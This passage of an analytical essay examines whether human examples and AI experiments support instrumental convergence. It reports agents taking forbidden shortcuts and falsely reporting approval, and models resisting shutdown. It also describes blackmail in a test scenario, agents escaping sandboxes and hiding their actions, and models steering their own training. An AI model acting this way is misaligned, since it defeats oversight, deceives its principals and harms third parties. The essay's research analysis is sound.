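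### Billionaires, conquerors and unambitious friends

On the alarming side, MIRI's essay uses a human example to argue against the hope that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky says the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault owns $170 billion. The same fraction of that is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you that much. Yudkowsky stresses that the comparison is meant to show only that being rich doesn't make people spend even small sums on goals they have no interest in.

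The Arnault comparison works well against the hope that a machine would spare Earth some sunlight, but it treats taking as refusing to give. Sunlight already reaches Earth, so a machine that enclosed the Sun would be taking it from us. The closer question is whether Arnault would pocket a stranger's $77 if nobody could stop him, and Thorstad's bank example suggests that many people wouldn't.

One of Yudkowsky's two replies to those who point to moderate people is that some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, don't. He adds that if an easygoing AI is less profitable, companies will keep building until they have one that isn't easygoing. This could be true even if grasping machines were rare. If 1% of designs were grasping and companies built a hundred independent ones, there would be a 63% chance of at least one grasping machine. But Thorstad's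 third claim is different, because it concerns a wide range of agents. Whether one grasping agent is enough for a catastrophe also depends on what everyone else can do about it. Musk, for example, has to deal with competitors, courts and tax collectors.

His other reply is that nobody has ever offered your unambitious friend the universe, so we can't infer that he would refuse it. That is a fair criticism of Thorstad's remark about world domination, since people who call it unappealing have never had the choice.

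An argument from history has the same problem. A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier post *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* objected that the case for AI takeover "proves too much". Hardly anyone fully shares the commenter's values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered them, and such attempts have been far rarer in history than the argument seems to predict. Another participant replied that the commenter was disputing a different premise, that the AI systems could take over very easily. People can seldom take over that easily, so their restraint may only reflect a lack of power.

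To tell restraint from weakness, we have to look at people who had overwhelming power, and they didn't all use it the same way. Yudkowsky points out that when Europeans reached the Americas, the gains from trade didn't protect the inhabitants, because their land could be worth more than their labour. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to conquer the world with them, though it had few bombs and such a war would have been ruinous. Conquest is common enough in history that we can't rely on the powerful to have scruples about outsiders, but we can't infer how often they hold back from a few cases that differ in so many ways.

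### Who may use the human cases?

Human examples support Bostrom's claim about goal realization, because money and freedom from interference do help with a great many aims. They also mostly support his claim about goal pursuit, as long as it concerns modest amounts of these things. They mostly count against catastrophic goal pursuit, with conquerors and dictators as the exceptions, but much of what restrains people might be missing in a machine without rivals.

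A writer who cites people's desire for money as evidence about machines can't then dismiss people's moderation as a quirk of our species. Both observations come from the same sample, so a reason to distrust one is a reason to distrust the other. Critics can make the opposite mistake by citing moderation as evidence and dismissing the desire for power, as LeCun did when he pointed to peaceful orangutans.

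Bostrom mostly avoids relying on a resemblance between people and machines, because he bases his argument on falling costs rather than human appetites. Thorstad avoids it too, provided his bank example is used only to refute the inference from "this would serve the agent's goals" to "the agent will do it". One person is enough to refute that inference, whether or not machines resemble him. But treating the example as a sign that machines will have scruples relies on the same resemblance that the money example needs.

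## Do the examples persuade people more than they should?

An example persuades too much if it changes people's minds more than it justifies as evidence. The money example should barely move a reader who already has an evolutionary explanation of why people want money. If such a reader starts an article undecided and finishes it 70% confident that agents in general seek resources, the example may have misled them, or it may have helped them follow a good general argument for the first time. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that could distinguish these two possibilities for any human example of instrumental convergence. The closest studies tested whole arguments for AI risk, human-like descriptions of AI, and metaphors about other subjects.

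### Whole arguments for AI risk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a second estimate. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average, about 24%, rose by only about 1.3 points.

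One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It had the same heading as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Readers rated it the third most "compelling", although it ranked ninth at raising their estimates. People's ratings of an argument are therefore a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, followed by arguments about dangerous new agents. But each argument had only about 45 readers, so the order could easily be due to chance.

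In the first round, the pollsters had listed counterarguments under each argument, and the result was the opposite. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them, though many of those who lowered theirs called the argument fairly compelling. Some of the counterarguments were comparisons with people. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which sets out the arguments used in the poll, includes the objection that corporations are already competent agents with their own goals, along with the question of why they aren't an existential risk too.

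Specialists changed their opinions even less. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who worked in AI or had studied it at graduate level. Each read one of four passages at random, including an excerpt from Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news story that didn't mention existential risk. Readers rated their agreement with nine statements before and after. The vivid scenario didn't change opinions by a statistically significant amount more than the news story did. But only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only a large difference.

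Before the reading, only 21% of Field's experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% knew at most its name. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Many of them must have reached that conclusion without the standard argument for it, perhaps from films, by imagining themselves in the machine's place, or by working out a version of the argument on their own.

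### Human-like wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested wording separately from content. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each. In one, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". They analysed answers from 815 American adults, who took a survey about AI before and after reading.

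The researchers analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the wording has an effect with how probable they are if it has none. When they pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of thirteen outcomes, including fear of losing control over AI, and was inconclusive on the thirteenth. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was also inconclusive.

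A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, and the evidence for both changes was very strong. Their views on losing control of AI didn't clearly change, but the survey used different questions on that topic before and after, which makes a change harder to detect.

Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to the substance of a text than to its style. If they are right, critics who want writers to stop using words like "wants" and "thinks" may be worrying about the wrong thing. An example such as "people with different ambitions all want money" is partly substance, because it gives the reader something that looks like a reason. The experiment didn't test examples like this, since its main articles were neutral explainers, and it measured only effects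 within one session.

### Beasts, viruses and prison guards

In the best-known experiments on persuasion by comparison, from 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave students a report on rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others read that it was a virus infecting the city. About three-quarters of the first group proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 56% of the second. According to National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?*, only 3% of the students named the metaphor when asked what had influenced them. Most pointed to the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions.

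Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, argued that the design lacked a neutral version, in which crime was called "a problem". They added one and ran four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. The metaphors made no detectable difference, but reading about crime did. In the second experiment, the average preference for enforcement rose from 0.75 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, whichever version people read. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a small effect of metaphor, but the fourth was designed to detect one.

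Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the effect had disappeared because people's view of one policy had changed. People saw neighbourhood watch schemes as enforcement in 2011 but as social reform by 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky recoded the answers to match, the effect reappeared in both teams' data. Recoding after the fact can produce false effects, so they also ran a new experiment with 521 people and only two options, police patrols and better schools. Of those who read about crime as a beast, 61.0% supported patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read about it as a virus.

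Whether that gap is statistically significant depends on the test used. In the reported test, people chose the policy matching their metaphor more than half the time (p = 0.039). But patrols were the more popular choice overall, and comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08. Party affiliation mattered much more, with 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats choosing patrols.

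Pooled results suggest that metaphors have a small persuasive effect. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, reports a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing attitudes. This is roughly equivalent to 53.5% of people agreeing with a metaphorical message and 46.5% with a literal one. The correlation rose to 0.42 when a single new metaphor came early in the message and described something the audience already knew about. Russell's coffee line was short and new when he first used it, but advanced AI is a very unfamiliar subject, so we can't assume the larger figure applies.

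Older research on single cases is closer to the money example than research on metaphors is. In 1980 the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed people a video interview with a prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. Viewers who saw the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general, and telling them that he was highly unusual made little difference. Readers who generalise from humans to all possible minds may be making the same mistake, and a warning that humans are an unusual kind of mind may not stop them. Vividness alone probably isn't the cause. In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research and found little evidence that vivid presentation makes a message more persuasive, though case histories often had more influence than statistics.

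People also readily see motives in things. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly all described it as a story about characters who chased, bullied or escaped from one another. Later studies found that people are more likely to think a gadget has a mind if it behaves unpredictably. Chatbots are unpredictable and also talk, so readers may need little encouragement to think that one wants something.

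### Gefter's ghost stories

The science writer Amanda Gefter thinks this readiness explains much of the fear of AI. In an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, she argues that stories of machines that want to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about us than about language models.

One of her cases is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In his telling, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, couldn't solve the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment. Gefter found in the transcripts that the researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card, and reminded it partway through that the worker could solve the puzzles. OpenAI's published account left this out. Gefter suspects that companies don't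 mind frightening people, because a frightening product sounds powerful.

Gefter treats Hinton's story of a chatbot that copied itself to avoid replacement in the same way. In the transcripts she quotes, researchers at the testing organisation Apollo Research had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. Gefter concludes that the chatbot cared about being shut down only because a human told it to. But the instruction was about renewable energy, and nobody told the chatbot to value staying switched on. Hinton's claim is that a system can get from the first goal to the second by itself.

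Melanie Mitchell offers Gefter an explanation of why the stories are persuasive. People who ask Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for a clip don't worry that it will hoard resources to make sure the clip gets made, because Sora doesn't talk to them. Her point about audiences is shrewd, but if conversation makes us see motives that aren't there, silence could also make us overlook a system that plans.

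Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it's false. If people would find these stories convincing whether or not machines tend to protect themselves, an audience's gasps have a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change our confidence. Gefter's explanation removes one bad reason for believing the thesis, the feeling that it must be true. Anyone with no other reason should stop believing it, but the explanation doesn't affect someone who has an argument. When Gefter asked Hinton whether the model Claude had a survival instinct, he replied with his usual argument about subgoals. To answer that, Gefter has to show what is wrong with the reasoning, and she turns to Mitchell's example of a person fetching coffee and Di Paolo's view that only something like a living body can care about existing. Her case against Hinton depends on those two objections, and the psychology doesn't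 strengthen it.

Critics such as Zador and LeCun, writing in *Scientific American*, also worry that such stories draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with three online experiments involving more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Even after reading dramatic warnings, people remained very concerned about problems such as job losses and discrimination.

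### The comfort of "it has no evolved drives"

The psychology that makes frightening examples convincing can also make reassuring ones too convincing. In the title of his essay for Human Progress, Boudry says that HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was afraid to die and that real AI systems aren't. Readers who picture HAL are likely to think that resisting shutdown comes from fear. When they learn that AI has no ancestors, hormones or fear of death, they may conclude that it couldn't have any reason to resist being switched off. Yet pressing the button was still the best move for Russell's coffee robot, which had no fear.

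Both audiences may therefore be assuming that a machine would resist us only if it felt as we do. The first worries because it thinks the machine does feel that way, while the second relaxes because it thinks the machine doesn't. In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, three times as many people moved down as up when they saw both sides, which suggests that reassurance can be at least as powerful as alarm. More than a third of Field's experts also agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly.

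A human example can also persuade people for a good reason. Someone may not grasp that the same resource can serve many goals until they think of money, and may then see that this is also true of energy or computing power. Their confidence rises because the example has helped them understand a sound argument, serving as an explanation rather than as evidence.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

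A fair test would randomly assign readers to one of three versions of the same short argument, that many goals require resources and so agents with different goals often have reason to acquire them. The first version would contain only the argument, the second would add that people with very different ambitions all want money, and the third would add a non-human example, such as Arbital's aliens building a power cable. A fourth group could read a decoy about AI and music, since even that raised some people's estimates in the AI Impacts poll.

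Readers would then say how likely each of Thorstad's three claims is, from the weakest, goal realization, to the strongest, catastrophic goal pursuit. They would also answer a question that the argument can help with but the example can't, such as whether Gallow's milk carrier would stop to gather resources first. A reader who has understood the argument should say no.

| What the researchers would measure | If the example mainly explains | If it persuades by resemblance |
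|---|---|---|
| Belief after the human and non-human examples | Rises by similar amounts | Rises more after the human one |
| Answers about the milk | More readers get it right | No more do, and perhaps fewer |
| Which claims gain | Mostly the first | All three, including disempowerment |

Both explanations could be partly right, and the table would show that too. For example, readers of the money version might do better on the milk question but also become more worried about disempowerment than the argument warrants.

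The hard part would be making the examples differ only in whether they mention people. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky looked for literal equivalents of "beast" and "virus", they found that "problem" and "horrific problem" also differed in meaning, vividness and emotional force. The experiment would need several examples of each kind, matched beforehand for how clear and interesting readers found them. It would also need about 660 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 61.0% and 53.4%.

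Even then, the experiment would measure the effect of reading an example once. Many people have come across the coffee line or the paperclip maker repeatedly over the years, in talks, videos and interviews. To test whether repetition makes the claim feel truer, researchers might have to show participants the same example every week for months.

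## Do AI systems now give better evidence than human examples?

When Omohundro and Bostrom wrote, no machine could make plans about the wider world, so people were the only capable agents anyone could watch pursuing instrumental goals. Researchers can now watch AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, reading files and using other software. They can give an agent the same task hundreds of times, change one condition and count how often its behaviour changes, which they can't do with a person's career.

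### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents seven jobs that an office might hand to remote IT staff. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually forbade. In one job, a team's cloud budget is running out. The agent can scale services down or ask for an extension, but it can also take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent must finish some analyses before its virtual machine closes, and it can tamper with the shutdown controls to keep the machine running.

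Ten models attempted every job under eight conditions, three times each, for 1,680 runs. Software scored each run from the final state of the files and accounts, so the score didn't depend on the agent's own report. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in about 17% of their runs, and the other eight models took it in 2.2% of theirs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took it.

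The conditions mattered a great deal. These are the counts for seven of them, with all models and jobs pooled:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with success critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
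| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is the kind of result economists were looking for when they offered volunteers power that would bring them no benefit. The agents had permission to use the shortcut in both conditions, but they used it almost only when it helped with the job. Raising the stakes had no effect.

When the researchers blocked the official route, agents could finish the job only by taking the shortcut, but they took it in only 18% of runs. In the budget job, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and said that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. The shortcut would have helped every agent, but only a minority took it, which is Thorstad's gap between goal realization and goal pursuit. Some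 of the other agents may not have found the shortcut or known how to use it.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that showing an action helps with one task doesn't show that it would help with many different final goals. The shortcuts in their tests also differ from job to job, and only some, such as acquiring resources and resisting shutdown, are on Bostrom's list. The agents may also have realised they were being tested. Reviewers found clear signs of this in only 11 transcripts, but a model could suspect a test without saying so in writing.

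### The same model at sixteen stages of training

A more recent paper, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, makes instrumental behaviour more common. The developers of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model, had released copies of it from many stages of training, and the experiment used 16 of them. Each copy responded to the same 76 prompts, on topics such as evading shutdown, hacking, copying itself and pretending to be well behaved. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning.

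After the model had learned from example answers, 25.0% of its responses did. The share rose to 38.2% after developers trained it on people's preferences between answers and to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the finished model. For a larger version of the model, the share fell from 35.5% after learning from examples to 22.4% at the end.

That counts against the expectation that optimising for a goal steadily increases instrumental behaviour. But this kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that software can check, such as solutions to maths problems and code that passes its tests. Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown would hardly help with those, so Bostrom's argument gives little reason to expect training on them to encourage either. The prompts also measured what the model wrote, not what it would do. When Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0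 Flash judge the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% on average, and on only 55% at the peak. The two judges agreed on 88% of the finished model's responses, so the low final figure is more reliable than the peak.

### Switching a model off

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the experiment that most resembles Russell's coffee robot. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and a message partway through warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that this is limited evidence, because none of the models had to cause significant harm to keep going, and most of the other models' results could even count against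 the idea that resistance is widespread.

The resistance also depended heavily on wording. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version:

- With no advance mention of a shutdown, the model went along with it immediately in 7% of runs. The measure was strict, because it counted even an attempt to hand in the answers early as a failure.
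- When the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and that the model should allow it, the figure was 84%.
- When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it was 100%.
- It stayed at 100% when the team also told the model that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer one.

Finally, the team went back to the vaguer instructions but asked the model to shut down only after it had handed in its answers. It complied every time. The team also tried this version and others on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which complied in all 500 runs of each version.

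Gemini's written reasoning suggests that the task was often unclear to it. In a third of the runs where it didn't comply with the shutdown in the first version, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Palisade's clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it, and Google DeepMind found that its own wording worked better than Palisade's.

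The team concluded that the experiment gives little evidence of a survival drive. A reader objected in the comments that a survival drive was never the point. The reader argued that the models had noticed that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and complied only because following clear instructions mattered more to them. A team member replied that a narrow kind of convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, was enough to explain the results without a general tendency toward self-preservation.

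The reader seems right about what the thesis says, since Russell's robot has no general urge to survive either. But that makes it more important that one clear sentence of instruction outweighed the reason to stay on every time in these short tasks. That reason was real but weak. The reader expects training on longer tasks to strengthen such reasons, which is plausible, but these experiments couldn't test it.

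In a harsher experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email account. The model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. In another, models from several companies still sometimes turned to blackmail after being told that the replacement would have the same goal. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with about 7% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test.

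### Incidents outside the tests

*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports three major incidents by September 2026 in which agents left the closed environments where they were supposed to work and took actions nobody had planned or authorised, including breaking into websites. In one, agents made up human identities to deceive people. In another, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board for solving tasks together, and some of them posed as its administrator. Moody is worried by this, but considers the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

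The best known example is the July attack in which hundreds of agents targeted Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the September interview that Ma summarised, Hinton said people had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents had also cooperated and hidden their actions from researchers. He took this as a case of systems whose main concern is to achieve whatever goal they are given. Arepo thinks the concept of instrumental convergence is too unclear to predict anything, and criticises its use to explain the attack.

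The incidents involved real websites and real people, so we needn't ask, as we must with the tests, whether the agents would behave the same way outside a laboratory. But unlike the tests, the incidents had no control group. Nobody ran the same agents on a task where outside access or a false identity would have been useless, so we can't tell how much the behaviour depended on its usefulness. The incidents do show that Mitchell's example of a person who fetches coffee without ever thinking of grabbing the world's resources is an unreliable guide to what an agent will do on an errand.

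### Three explanations for the same act

Suppose a language model edits a file to stop its computer shutting down. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Means-end reasoning.** The model works out that it can't finish the job if the computer is off.
- **Imitation.** It learned to write from an enormous amount of human text, in which people want to live and fictional computers refuse to be switched off, and it continues the pattern.
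- **Habit.** Training rewarded it for getting round obstacles, and it now does so whether or not this helps.

Only means-end reasoning would make the act an example of instrumental convergence. The explanations predict different things when the researchers change the situation:

| Change | Means-end reasoning | Imitation | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job is finished before the shutdown | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue, as a person's would | Resistance may continue if the situation resembles training |
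| A successor will pursue the same goal | Little reason to resist | Resistance may continue | Resistance may continue |
| The model plays a different character with the same goal | Little change | Possibly a large change | Little change |
| Developers reward different behaviour in training | Little change if the model plans as well and wants the same things | Change only if the character changes | Large change |

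In practice, imitation and reasoning overlap. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict what David does next, a model has to keep track of his aims and how he might achieve them. A model that imitates people therefore also imitates their planning, and we may not be able to say whether an act was imitation or reasoning. We can still ask whether the model wants to keep running as a means to another goal.

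### What the tests can tell apart

The maths experiment included the change in the table's top row, and all three models that Google DeepMind tested accepted shutdown once they had finished. This fits means-end reasoning and counts against a strong fear of death copied from people. It is weaker evidence against milder forms of imitation, because a model imitating a conscientious employee would also stop when the work was done.

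The blackmail experiment came closer to the case of the successor, and its result points the other way. A model that wants only to see its goal achieved has little reason to blackmail anyone to prevent a replacement that shares the goal, but some models did so anyway. They may not have believed that the replacement would share it, or they may have been acting out a thriller, since the story had a villain, a secret and a deadline.

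Fortune (2026) reports University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, behavior that is also hard to explain as means-end reasoning. The researchers suggested that it might reflect patterns in human data, since people try to save those they love and even strangers, or a general aversion to harming other agents. They hadn't shown that either was the cause. A planner might also protect an ally it expected to need, so a good test would check whether models protect another model that is plainly of no use to them.

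The permitted-but-useless condition in *Instrumental Choices* gives the best evidence on whether agents take shortcuts out of habit. If they did, they should have kept taking them in that condition, but they did so in only one of 210 runs. Reviewers confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to get its job done, and in 74 of these it had tried the official route first. The agents seem to have been responding to an obstacle. But training might have rewarded getting round an obstacle once the proper way fails, in which case habit and reasoning would predict the same behaviour.

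The best evidence for imitation comes from experiments that keep a model's task the same and change only what its training implies about its character. A model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may start to say that it wants to harm people or take over the world. This doesn't happen when the training requests openly ask for insecure code, though the code is the same. Marks and colleagues explain that secretly sabotaged code suggests a malicious author, and the model takes on the rest of that author's personality. They also cite an experiment in which a model trained on more descriptions of badly behaved AI became a worse-behaved assistant, and one trained on more descriptions of well-behaved AI became a better-behaved one, though power was equally useful to both.

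In their strangest example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, Bostrom's own illustration. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in the later stages of training would have encouraged that goal, and conclude that the model was drawing on familiar stories about AI. So the standard examples of instrumental convergence now help shape the models that researchers test for it. If a model refuses to be switched off because it couldn't fetch the coffee, it might have reasoned its way there or might be repeating Russell's example.

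The reasons that models give may not settle the matter. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects recent cases. Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its own training to preserve its values, which is very close to Bostrom's goal-content integrity. GLM-5.3 wrote that resisting shutdown was a pattern that training must not reinforce, and attributed this to "P(Doom) reasoning", slang for thinking about the probability that AI destroys humanity. Both models seem to think several steps ahead about the effects of their own training, as means-end reasoners would, but GLM-5.3 also uses the vocabulary of people who write about AI safety on the internet.

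Yudkowsky (2026) gives a reason to distrust such statements altogether. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, he argues that the part of a model that chats and apologises doesn't seem to control the part that writes code. He compares the chatting part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who passed on sincere assurances of friendship and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. *Instrumental Choices* gives this some support, since a few of its agents' final reports were false. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described a transfer as approved by finance when it wasn't. If Yudkowsky is right, we should give more weight to experiments that record what a model does when its situation changes than to anything it writes about its motives.

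The tests make it unlikely that the most closely studied models have a strong, general desire to survive, and they show that usefulness affects what agents do. They don't separate reasoning from a well-learned habit of completing tasks, and the evidence for imitation comes mostly from different experiments on different models. A proper comparison would make all the changes in the table to the same model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) may help with the question of habit. It introduces a way to measure how much each pressure in reinforcement learning helps make a trait more common, which researchers have so far mostly argued about qualitatively. Applying this method to a model like OLMo might explain why instrumental responses became more common and then rarer.

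### Seeking power for no reason

All of Thorstad's claims start from the idea that power would help an agent achieve its goals. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that a model could be dangerous without having that reason to seek power. Taylor thinks both imitation and reinforcement learning can leave a model with a tendency to seek power that doesn't serve any plan, unlike the machine in the usual scenarios, which weighs its chances before it tries to take over.

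Reinforcement learning might teach a model to get extra access to computer systems even when it has no use for it. If extra access helps in most training tasks, training strengthens the tendency to get it each time, and the model may carry that tendency into tasks where the access doesn't help. Similarly, Hsee's volunteers earned more chocolates than they went on to eat.

Taylor's worry also depends on the uneven abilities of current models. They can be very good at small tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, and poor at judging whether a particular step would advance a larger plan. Such a model might successfully carry out dangerous steps in a plan that had no chance of working. Under Carlsmith's rule, a low chance of success would deter an employee from robbing her company, but it wouldn't deter someone who can't estimate that chance. Taylor concludes that this danger will arrive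 before the danger from rational power-seeking, and that safety researchers should pay more attention to controlling which options a model has.

One could object that a habit of gathering a bit more than the task needs isn't pointless. People save money and buy insurance without knowing what will go wrong, and an agent that faces thousands of unpredictable tasks would be wise to keep something in reserve too. A model might have this habit without explicitly calculating its benefits, just as people wear seat belts without working out why on every drive. On this view, training instilled the habit because it is useful across many tasks, and this is one way that convergence comes about.

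The objection is good when the extra access might be useful later, but it fails when the agent can see that the access won't be, which is the case that matters for Taylor's argument. The ten models in *Instrumental Choices* took a single shortcut in 210 runs, which suggests they had little tendency to take access they had no use for. But the jobs were short and the models had permission to take the useless shortcuts, so the test doesn't show whether a model would break rules or take risks for power it couldn't use.

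### Prediction by inheritance

Besides instrumental convergence, Bostrom listed two ways to predict what a superintelligent machine would want. If its designers are competent, we can predict that it will pursue the goal they chose. If it is a detailed copy of a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives.

A language model imitates human writing, not a human brain, so any human traits it inherits are copied less directly and less exactly. But if imitation explains much of what models do, human wants are still evidence about models. We could predict that a model will write as if it wanted money because people write that way, and the prediction might hold even if money were useless to it. In one case that Marks and colleagues describe, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer, although it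 had no use for one.

A model that inherited human wants would also inherit those that conflict with convergent instrumental goals. It might avoid bad news, as people who turned down a test for Huntington's disease did, put a cause above its own survival, as hunger strikers have, or have scruples about robbing a bank. Human contentment tells us little about a machine with no rivals if the machine's instrumental goals arise by convergence, but it is as good a guide as human greed if the machine inherited its goals from us.

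It is harder to know whose wants the model inherits. Marks and colleagues think that pre-training teaches a model to portray many characters, and that later training settles on one of them, the helpful assistant. Studies of models' internal workings place this character near helpful human professionals, so a survey of what the average person wants may be a poor guide to what the assistant wants. Written characters aren't a fair sample of people either, because writers tend to choose dramatic events, such as a computer locking out its crew, over ordinary ones, such as a widower taking his heart pills. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories to the training data about AI systems that are comfortable with being switched off, to give models better examples to copy.

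Bostrom thought that prediction from instrumental reasons would become more useful as machines became more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. Prediction from inheritance, by contrast, should become less reliable as later training changes what the model started with. Marks and colleagues don't know how completely the assistant character explains current models' behaviour, or how that will change. If they are mostly right about today's models, the money example may predict their behaviour fairly well, though not because money is useful for every aim.

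Language models learn from human text, which also weakens the case for treating AI systems as a fresh test of the thesis. If a computer developed without any human influence protected itself in order to finish its work, it would be evidence from a second kind of mind. To the extent that imitation explains a language model's behaviour, observing the model is another way of observing people. The ten models in *Instrumental Choices* learned from much the same human text, so they are no more independent of one another than people are.
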